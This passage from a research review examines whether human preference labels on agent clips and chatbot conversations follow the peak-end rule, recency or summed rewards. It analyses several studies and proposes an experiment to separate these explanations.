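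This seems like a better account of human labellers than one that requires them to be right about the future. The delivery labels can't test it properly, because the researchers excluded many of the people who had false beliefs about the game. A good fit also wouldn't show that labellers were looking ahead, because if someone just remembered the final state best, the model could record that as part of $\hat V$.

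A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision but had a good outcome. The full regret model scores the decision, so luck earns no credit, whereas it does when the end-state value is added to the partial return. The original game involved no chance, so it couldn't distinguish between these two models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, and tried to steer people towards one model or the other by changing the question. With ten people per group, neither question significantly moved answers towards its intended model. It remains unclear how much credit labellers give for a lucky ending.

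One way to avoid estimating end-state values is to compare complete attempts at a task. No reward remains once the van has arrived, so regret and partial return predict the same preference between two complete attempts from the same starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites Knox and colleagues' finding as a reason to compare complete attempts when using simulated labels, and acknowledges that this makes it harder to tell which steps contributed to the result. Simulated judges don't forget anything, but a person would have to watch a much longer clip, so her memory of it would be more likely to affect her answer.

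## Robot-arm corrections and chat ratings

People who supervise a robot can stop it partway through a task and show it what to do instead, and the moment they choose is a clue to how well they thought it was doing. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, looked for that clue in 876 corrections made by 120 people, who could interrupt a robot arm while it picked up objects and put them down.

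Nobody recorded these people's opinions from moment to moment, so Wang compared two guesses about how those opinions changed. The first is a steady decline, in which each moment before the interruption seems slightly worse than the one before it. The second, "peak and drop", borrows from the peak-end rule and assumes that the robot seems to improve until some best moment, then get worse until the person steps in.

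Each guess implies which of two neighbouring moments was better, and these comparisons replace preference labels. For example, a steady decline implies that the third moment was better than the fourth, while a peak at the tenth moment implies that the fourth was better. A neural network then learns to give moments scores that fit these comparisons. With peak and drop, the program also has to estimate where each peak was, so it alternates between adjusting the scores and moving the peaks.

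Wang judged the guesses by how useful the scores were for predicting where the arm's goal lay and how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. To predict the goal, the program checked a grid of possible goals, one centimetre apart, and found where the assumed comparisons fitted best. Its error is zero if its probabilities exactly match a narrow bell curve around the true goal.

| Source of the comparisons | Goal-inference error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
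|---|---|---|
| Peak and drop | 0.239 ± 0.064 | 1.109 ± 0.027 |
| Steady decline | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.938 ± 0.027 |
| The correction itself | 0.073 ± 0.046 | 1.182 ± 0.038 |

These figures are for nonlinear networks, with 95% confidence intervals. The method in the last row uses no data from before the interruption. It is based on the assumption that each moment of the person's own movement was better than the matching moment of the movement it replaced. This method was the best at finding the goal but poor at predicting when someone would step in. Of the two guesses about the time before the interruption, steady decline did better on both tasks.

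### Which differences were significant

In the text, Wang reports significance only for comparisons with a combined model, which uses the steady decline before the interruption and the correction afterwards. The combined model did significantly better than peak and drop on both tasks (*p* < .001), but didn't differ significantly from steady decline on either.

It doesn't follow that steady decline was significantly better than peak and drop, but the confidence intervals suggest it was. For forecasting, they are well apart, at 0.911 to 0.965 and 1.082 to 1.136. For goal inference, they overlap slightly, but a rough calculation from them gives a p-value of about .02.

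Both intervals come from 30 training runs that reused the same corrections, so they measure how much the results vary with randomness in training and in how the data was split. They don't measure how much the results would change with a different group of 120 people.

The forecasting result also depends on which moments the program compares. When it compared only neighbouring moments, steady decline won in all seven forecasting settings that Wang tried. When it also compared moments further apart, peak and drop won in four of the seven.

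Peak and drop may also have been at a disadvantage because the program never placed a peak in the first fifth of the time before the interruption. If the arm headed the wrong way from the start, the program therefore still treated the arm's first movements as improving.

### Why this doesn't test the peak-end rule

Suppose a person's opinion of the robot runs 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in one attempt and 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 in another, where higher is better. The first is a steady decline and the second is a peak and drop. If the best moment counts as the peak, both attempts have a peak of 5, an end of 1 and a peak-end average of 3. The rule predicts the same overall judgement for both, so finding out which pattern is more common can't test the rule.

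The people supervising the arm stepped in while the attempt was still going on, so their interventions were closer to moment ratings than to retrospective evaluations. Wang based the steady decline on research suggesting that people monitor an action continuously and intervene once enough deviations have built up. Someone who does this is reacting partly to what she has already seen, so her intervention isn't purely a moment rating.

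Wang tried multiplying older scores by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 per step, as in the discounted sum, but usually got the best forecasts without discounting them. Older scores therefore help a program predict when a person will step in, but the person may still give more weight to recent moments.

### One poor turn in a chat

Ratings of chatbots come closer to a test, because researchers can ask people to rate each reply and then the whole conversation. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) did this in *SENSE-7* for 695 conversations, each between one of 109 employees of a large technology company and one of four chatbots. The employees chose their own topics, from writing tasks to personal problems.

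After each chat, the employee rated the empathy of every reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), both overall and on seven dimensions, such as whether the chatbot understood her feelings. She could also say that empathy wasn't relevant to a reply. She then rated the whole conversation on the same seven dimensions, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. She rated the replies after the chat had ended, so these aren't strictly moment ratings. Going back over every reply first could also have affected her ratings of the whole conversation.

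Conversations with at least one poor turn scored 0.657 points lower overall (*p* < .001). That is a large difference on a five-point scale. By comparison, a chatbot with no special instructions scored 0.35 points lower than the same chatbot told to be empathetic.

The figure of 0.657 comes from a statistical model that controlled for many other things:

- which chatbot the person used
- her age, gender, empathy and habits of managing emotion
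- her attitudes to AI
- the topic, its importance to her and how much empathy she wanted
- her mood beforehand

The model also accounted for some people generally giving higher scores than others. But it had no term for where in the conversation the poor turn came, so the result can't show whether a bad ending lowered scores more than a bad start.

The model didn't include the average rating of the turns either, so it's hard to tell whether the worst turn had any special weight. An average chat had ten turns, and people judged empathy relevant in 46% of them, or about 4.6 turns. If one of those turns drops from a 4 to a 2, their average falls by about 0.43. If it drops to a 1, the average falls by about 0.65, which is almost exactly the reported effect.

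Most poor turns were milder than that, since a single poor rating on one dimension was enough to count. Suh and colleagues write that even a single poor turn substantially lowered the overall rating, but they compared chats with no poor turns to chats with one or more, and the second group could include chats with several.

Chat length is another possible confounder that they left out of this model. Chats with a poor turn averaged 11.7 turns and the others 9.5, perhaps because a longer chat gives a bot more chances to go wrong, or because people keep typing when they haven't got what they need.

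It is unclear whether a poor turn would count as a peak under the peak-end rule. In a mostly pleasant chat, a mildly poor reply is the trough, and in the 2022 meta-analysis the trough predicted overall judgements less well than the peak and end did. A very bad reply could be the most intense moment and therefore the peak. Suh and colleagues have shared 672 anonymised conversations with other researchers. With the turn ratings in order, researchers could directly compare the worst turn, the last turn and the average.

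### Do early turns count most?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) state the opposite of recency in *Enjoy Your Talk*, a chatbot benchmark, saying that early turns have a disproportionate influence on how good a conversation seems. They attribute this to Gooding and Grefenstette's *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), but that study didn't compare the weight of early and late turns, and nobody in it rated individual turns.

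The dataset contained about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant, averaging 8.7 turns, each with one satisfaction rating. The researchers converted every turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far apart the turns were. A model that used only these distances and the timing of the turns picked the more satisfying of two conversations 68% of the time. A language model that read the full transcript was right 70% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 80%.

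The claim about early turns probably comes from the paper's results on the assistant's first reply. Satisfaction fell once that reply was more than a certain distance in meaning from the user's request. However, several measures of the end of the conversation also predicted satisfaction, including the distance between the assistant's last reply and the user's goal. Oddly, satisfaction was higher when that distance was larger, so distance in meaning is not a simple measure of quality.

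Gooding and Grefenstette also looked at how satisfaction varied with both the quality of the first reply and "volatility", the average change in meaning from one turn to the next. Satisfaction was highest in stable conversations with a poor first reply and lowest in volatile conversations with a good one. If anything, this suggests that people can forgive a bad start. But it isn't clean evidence about later turns, because the volatility measure covers the whole conversation, including the first reply.

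The size of these combined effects is also doubtful. The researchers measured each one as the gap between the highest and lowest satisfaction on a fitted surface, and the largest gap was 12.03. Two ratings on a five-point scale can't differ by more than 4, so the surface must reach impossible values somewhere, probably in corners with few real conversations.

Gooding and Grefenstette also found that in casual chats, the highest closeness between any reply and its prompt significantly predicted satisfaction, while the average closeness did not. They interpret this as a sign that one very good moment can raise satisfaction with a whole conversation, which would be a peak effect. But they tested the two measures separately and didn't check whether one was a reliably better predictor than the other.

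Each extra turn also went with a drop of about 0.08 points in satisfaction. This isn't strong evidence against duration neglect, which allows longer episodes to score worse if their moments are worse. A chat may run long because the assistant keeps getting things wrong.

In their own tests, Gong and colleagues found what they call the warm-up effect, in which 16 of the 17 chatbots scored lower on empathy in their first two replies than in later ones. But the language model that gave those scores also played the user. Even with human judges, low scores for early turns wouldn't show that those turns count for more in an overall judgement.

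Their scoring doesn't give early turns extra weight in practice, either. In the main setting, the first two turns each get a weight of 0.10 and the remaining turns share the other 0.80, so every turn in a ten-turn conversation gets 0.10. Some conversations stop early. In a six-turn conversation, the last four turns get 0.20 each, twice as much as each of the first two.

### Using the rule to choose which moments people rate

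In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) assume the peak-end rule holds and use it to save raters work. Researchers often measure a player's excitement during a video game by having her watch a recording and rate her excitement throughout. This is tiring, so Moon and colleagues ask her to rate only the moments when her excitement probably changed direction.

A neural network first predicts these moments. It learned from recordings of more than 120 people playing nine games. In training, it compared short stretches of play one second apart and predicted whether excitement had risen, fallen or stayed the same. For a new recording, it predicts a curve of the player's excitement, and the program cuts a clip of at least five seconds around each high or low point. The player rates those clips, and the program connects the ratings with straight lines.

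This stretches the peak-end rule a long way. Moon and colleagues treat every turning point as both the peak of one event and the end of the event before it, so a two-minute game has many peaks and many ends. They also want to recover the whole curve of moment ratings, but the rule is about a single overall judgement. Even if the moments between the peak and the end hardly affect that judgement, their ratings needn't lie on a straight line. The players never gave an overall rating of a game, so the study can't test the rule.

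The network's clips matched the real turning points better than clips from four other methods, including random selection and a similar network that predicted the level of excitement directly.

The researchers then asked 25 people to play a shooting game three times and rate their excitement in a different way each time. They rated one full recording, one set of selected clips, and one set of clips that they could preview before rating. With previews, they reported less mental and physical effort than with the full recording and more confidence in their ratings. Sixteen liked the clips with previews best, seven preferred the full recording, and two preferred the clips without previews.

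The benefit may have come more from the previews than from the choice of clips. Without previews, the selected clips offered little benefit over the full recording, and nobody tested the full recording with previews. The previews also cancelled the intended time savings. The clips covered 68% of a recording on average, so watching each one twice takes about 136% of the recording's length.

The players didn't judge the finished curves from the preview version to be significantly less accurate than the full ones. To measure accuracy more directly, Moon and colleagues took each player's full set of ratings, kept the parts around its turning points and rebuilt the rest. Agreement between the rebuilt curves and the originals averaged 0.67, where 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, given that the parts they kept covered about 72% of each recording and came from the original ratings.

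## What the findings predict for labels on trajectory segments

None of these studies compared people's moment-by-moment ratings of an agent's clip with their choice between two clips. Any estimate of how far the peak-end rule affects preference labels therefore has to come from experiments on pain, films, coins and sales figures. Labelling clips differs from those experiments in several ways, most of which should weaken the effect.

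### How labelling differs from the experiments

| Condition | Experiments on pain and films | Labelling clips of an agent | Likely effect on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip length | Half a minute to over an hour | One second to a whole attempt at a task | Weaker in short clips, because the labeller can remember more of them |
| Felt or watched | People mostly judged their own feelings | The labeller judges how well the agent does | Probably weaker, though doctors watching colonoscopies also neglected duration |
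| Presentation | One episode after another | Often two clips side by side | Neither clip is fresher in memory, but the effect within each clip is unclear |
| Replay | None | Sometimes unlimited | Weaker, especially for the ending |
| Emotional range | Often strong, and mostly all good or all bad | Mostly mild, with an occasional crash | Weaker for ordinary clips than for crashes |

Clips have become longer since Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots that copy recorded human movements, cuts each simulated attempt into five-second windows. Six doctoral researchers in robotics watched two robots attempt the same movement in sync. They chose the better one, said the two were similar, or said they couldn't compare them.

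A five-second clip is much easier to remember than a colonoscopy, but recency could still affect how people judge it. Most of the men in the coin experiment favoured streams that ended well, even though a stream of 17 coins lasted only about six seconds.

Liu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the labels, then let it use only the first part of each clip. Its agreement with the annotators rose steadily as that part grew from one second to five. This fits recency, but also any rule that uses the whole clip. Giving the network only the last second would be more informative. If endings have extra weight, the last second should predict the labels better than the first. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because a robot's errors can build up during a movement, so the last second may simply contain more of them.

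Other projects show labellers complete attempts at a task. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 labels on pairs of clips in which a simulated off-road robot drives to a goal, with the same start, goal and obstacles in both clips. The labeller also ticks reasons for her choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, asked three people to compare 200 pairs of videos of robots handling objects, and took the majority vote. If memory causes the peak-end pattern, labels like these should show it more strongly, because a long attempt gives people more to forget than a five-second window.

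### Does replaying a clip help?

Bewley and Lecue let participants watch both clips in a loop for as long as they liked, to try to weaken the peak-end effect. They didn't compare this with a single showing, so there is no evidence of how much it helped.

It may not have helped much. They estimate that 600 to 620 labels take a person about an hour, or roughly six seconds each. At that pace, a labeller would see a three-second pair of clips only twice.

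Looping should also weaken the ending's effect on the label more than the peak's. When a clip restarts straight after its last frame, the labeller may make up her mind halfway through the second showing, when the ending is no longer the last thing she has seen. A peak such as a crash is still the most striking moment however often she watches it.

Playing two clips at once, side by side, prevents one from being fresher in memory than the other, but it could also give sudden events more weight. A labeller can look closely at only one clip at a time, and a fall in one will probably draw her eyes away from steady walking in the other.

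Bewley and Lecue have some indirect evidence that people's labels differed from a plain sum. They first used labels from a program that knew the true rewards, and their agents did well or nearly well on all four tasks. When they used labels from 62 people on the same clips, the agents failed at two of the four tasks. In one of these, the agent had to cross a maze to reach food. It learned to solve most of the maze but had no incentive to go on to the food.

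They suspect the collection of clips caused this, because most attempts that got that far also reached the food. But the program had labelled pairs from the same collection, so the people's labels probably contributed too. Ordinary mistakes could explain the labels' contribution as easily as extra attention to peaks or endings.

Repetition may also dull a labeller's feelings. The *HumanTracker* network was trained on about 12,000 pairs, or roughly 2,000 per annotator if they shared the work equally. By the thousandth pair, an annotator probably isn't very upset to see a robot stumble. If the peak-end rule depends on strong emotion, it may therefore apply less to these labels.

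### A short crash against many ordinary steps

The peak-end rule predicts that one brief crash or success will outweigh a lot of ordinary behaviour. Suppose two robots each walk for five seconds, or 250 frames at *HumanTracker*'s 50 frames a second. One is slow and earns 1 point per frame. The other is fast and earns 2 points per frame, except during a stumble in the middle, when it loses 10 points per frame.

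If the stumble lasts 20 frames, or 0.4 seconds, the fast robot's total is

$$230 \times 2 - 20 \times 10 = 260$$

The slow robot's total is 250, so a labeller who adds up the frames prefers the fast one. She would prefer the slow one if the stumble lasted one frame longer. A peak-end labeller gives the slow robot 1 and the fast robot (−10 + 2) / 2 = −4, however short the stumble is. Researchers could test this by stretching the stumble from a tenth of a second to a full second while keeping the clips the same length. The change should make little difference to a peak-end labeller.

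Severe penalties for crashes wouldn't be enough to show that labellers overweight the worst moment. A crash may really be as bad as hundreds of ordinary steps, in which case a plain sum over the steps predicts the same labels. Sometimes the worst moment is the right thing to judge. A labeller who cares about safety should pay attention to how close a robot came to an obstacle, and Nayak and colleagues measure clearance by the smallest gap along the path.

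Instructions can have a similar effect. The *HumanTracker* annotators first had to check whether either robot failed to complete the movement or lost its balance. They compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency and naturalness, in that order, only if both robots passed. A fall therefore has a large effect on these labels by design, so that effect is weak evidence about what the annotators remembered.

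The *HumanTracker* results also suggest that the rules usually agree on ordinary pairs. One simple measure averages the position errors of points on the robot's body, with no extra weight on the worst moment or the last. It matched the annotators' preference 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the trained network. The network also received information about forces and foot contact, so the gap may not come from peaks or endings.

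An example from Wang and colleagues shows why ordinary pairs of clips reveal so little about how people judge them. In both clips, a robot puts an object in a basket, but in one it fails its first grasp and has to try again. Their automated judge, an AI model that interprets video, chose the smoother attempt. A person would probably do the same, whether she added up the steps, averaged them or remembered only the worst one.

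### Reordering the same steps

Specially constructed pairs can distinguish between the rules. In the table below, each number is the value of one step, and higher is better. The last column uses the same discount as the myopic teacher.

| Segment | Step values | Sum | Peak-end average | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 3 | 12.3 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 8, 4 | 12 | 6 | 11.2 |
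| C | 8, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 12 | 6 | 9.2 |
| D | 0, 0, 4, 8, 0 | 12 | 4 | 10.4 |

Of the three rules, only peak-end ranks B above A. B and C have the same sum and the same peak-end average, so only recency ranks them differently.

However, comparing A with B separates the two rules only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.83. Below that, the discounted sum also ranks B higher, because B's high values come late. Comparing A with C separates the rules over a wider range of $\gamma$. C's best step comes first, so the discounted sum ranks A higher until $\gamma$ drops to about 0.26, while the peak-end rule ranks C higher.

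Another problem with comparing A and B is that a labeller may not value the steps as the experimenter intended. If an 8 feels like 12 to her, B's total becomes 16 and she prefers it to A just by adding up the steps. Comparing B, C and D avoids this problem because they contain the same five steps in different orders. A labeller who adds up step values must be indifferent between them, whatever each step is worth to her.

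The most useful pair is therefore C and D. The sum predicts indifference, the peak-end rule predicts a preference for C, and recency predicts a preference for D when $\gamma$ is above about 0.44.

The order of events can also matter for good reasons. In one of the simulated tasks in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key, so a clip that shows the key and then the treasure is better than one that shows the reverse. A different order can also leave a robot in a better final position, which the regret-based formula already accounts for.

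People's choices between clips from ordinary training are harder to interpret because the two clips in a pair generally begin in different situations. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arose because they didn't assume that they could reset the agent to a chosen state.

### What equal-length clips hide

If both clips in every pair are the same length, nobody has to choose between five good steps and ten, so the labels can't show whether people neglect duration.

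This matters little if the goal is to measure how well a robot moves. The *HumanTracker* score for a long attempt is an average over its windows, weighted by their length, so ten minutes of steady walking scores the same as one minute. It matters more for an agent that maximises a *sum* of rewards, because what the agent should do depends on whether another minute of walking is worth anything. In the delivery game, labels on equal-length segments couldn't reveal whether each move cost money or earned it.

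Complete attempts can differ in length, so labellers can take length into account. But seeing "shorter path" on a list of possible reasons also reminds them of it. People gave duration more weight when a question drew attention to it, so duration neglect will probably be weaker in Nayak and colleagues' labels than in labels from people who only answer "which is better?".

### What peak-end labels do to a summed reward model

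Suppose a robot stumbles and starts to recover, and its five steps are worth 0, −2, −5, −8 and −4, where 0 is neutral. An engineer cuts two overlapping segments from this attempt. Segment E, (0, −2, −5, −8), stops at the worst moment. Segment F, (−2, −5, −8, −4), starts and ends one step later. These are the 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4 records with the signs reversed and a neutral step added to the start of the first to make the lengths equal.

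| Rule | Score for E | Score for F | Probability of choosing F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −15 | −19 | 0.02 |
| Peak-end average | −8 | −6 | 0.88 |

The probabilities come from putting the scores straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. If labellers follow the peak-end rule, 88% of them choose F, although F is worse in total.

A reward model that adds up steps can match that 88% only by making F's total 2 points higher than E's. Both segments contain the −2, −5 and −8 steps, which cancel out. The whole difference must come from the two remaining steps, the mildly bad one in F and the neutral one in E:

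$$\hat r(\text{mildly bad}) - \hat r(\text{neutral}) = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

The true difference is −4. An agent that could choose between the two kinds of step would choose the mildly bad one every time. Over 100 steps it would collect 200 more points than if it took only neutral steps, although its true score would be 400 points lower.

Real training uses many pairs, and some of them would push the reward back down. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of pair:

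- E against F, where the peak-end labeller chooses F, the segment with the mildly bad step, 88% of the time.
- (−2, −5, −8, 0) against F, where she chooses F 12% of the time.
- (0, 0, 0, 0) against (0, −4, 0, 0), where she chooses the segment with the mildly bad step 12% of the time.

On average, she chooses the segment with the mildly bad step 37% of the time, so the best-fitting reward for that step is about 0.5 below neutral, which is in the right direction but the wrong size. If she also compares (0, −8, 0, 0) with the neutral segment, the −8 step gets a reward of −4. The mildly bad step then counts for about an eighth as much as the −8 step, when it should count for half as much.

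The effect also depends on how the engineer assigns credit to individual steps. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) estimates one score for each clip, divides it equally among the clip's steps, and gives each kind of step the average of its shares. If E and F have peak-end scores of −8 and −6, each step in E gets −2 and each step in F gets −1.5. The mildly bad step appears only in F, so it again gets a higher reward than the neutral step. If the labeller used the sum instead, the shares would be −3.75 in E and −4.75 in F, and the two steps would be in the right order.

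Nayak and colleagues' reward model gives later steps less weight, which is the opposite of a recency effect. Each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the fiftieth has about 1/175 of the weight of the first. If a labeller cares equally about both, the model can match her choices only by giving the fiftieth step a reward about 175 times larger. Their training also penalises large rewards, so the model will probably underestimate how much she cares about endings in long clips.

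An engineer could remove some of the extra weight on endings by cutting several clips that contain the same stumble but end at different points, then averaging their labels. The extra weight on the worst moment would remain, because the stumble is the peak of every clip that contains it.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In a useful experiment, each step would have a known value and labellers would have no reason to care what happens after the clip. For example, a simulated cart could drive past five stations and collect between zero and eight parcels at each. Each parcel is worth one point and disappears through a hatch, so labellers can't judge the total from the size of a pile. The cart always starts and finishes in the same place, then switches off for good.

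Every run therefore has the same end-state value, as in the complete attempts that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares. The parcels at one station should also be unrelated to those at the next, or labellers could reasonably treat a good ending as a sign of improvement.

Participants would need to learn what a parcel is worth, but not how to calculate a total. Training in the "score so far", like that given by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, could hide the effect that the cart experiment is meant to detect, so only a comparison group should receive it.

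The labellers would then choose between segments A, B, C and D, with each number standing for the parcels collected at one station. The researchers would randomise which clip appears on the left and require a choice, so that indifference shows up as an even split. They would also vary two things:

- **Length.** Some clips have five stations. Others have fifty, with each load repeated ten times in a row.
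- **Replay.** Some labellers see each clip once, while others see it in a loop for as long as they like.

In the longer clips, a discount of 0.9 per station shrinks to about 0.35 over ten stations. Recency no longer predicts a preference for D over C once the discount falls below 0.44. It still predicts a preference for A over C, so that comparison still works.

Another pair of runs, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 0, 1), would test the effect of the peak without relying on how people value large loads. Most people should prefer the second run. The researchers would then put an 8 at the third station of both runs. The second run's total would still be higher by 2, but the peak-end averages would now be equal, so a peak-end labeller should become indifferent. A weaker preference wouldn't prove much, since two parcels may be harder to notice next to eight.

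Another group of labellers could be shown the correct total above each clip. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw such totals while they labelled segments, as a reference for close calls. In some kinds of comparison, most of them reportedly still preferred the segment with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. That isn't evidence for the peak-end rule, since the volunteers may have cared about things that the reward formula left out. In the cart experiment only the parcels matter, so if labellers still preferred C to D with both totals on screen, they couldn't simply have forgotten the early parcels.

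| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | Labellers clearly prefer C to D, or D to C |
| Peak-end rule | They prefer D to C, or the two extra parcels matter just as much next to an 8 |
| Recency | They prefer C to A, or are indifferent between B and C |
| End-state value | The order of the loads still matters although every run ends in the same state |
| Limited memory | Order matters just as much in short, looping clips as in long clips shown once |
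| Duration neglect | They clearly prefer ten stations with 3 parcels each to five such stations |

If each person makes one choice per pair, the researchers would need about 200 people in each of the four combinations of length and replay to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split.

But one choice per person could also hide an effect. If half the labellers follow the peak-end rule and half favour recent moments, C and D will each get about half the votes, as they would if everyone added up the parcels. About a quarter of the men in the coin experiment showed no recency, so a mixture like this is quite possible. Each labeller should therefore see several versions of the C and D pair, with different numbers but the same structure, so that researchers can tell consistent preferences from guesses.
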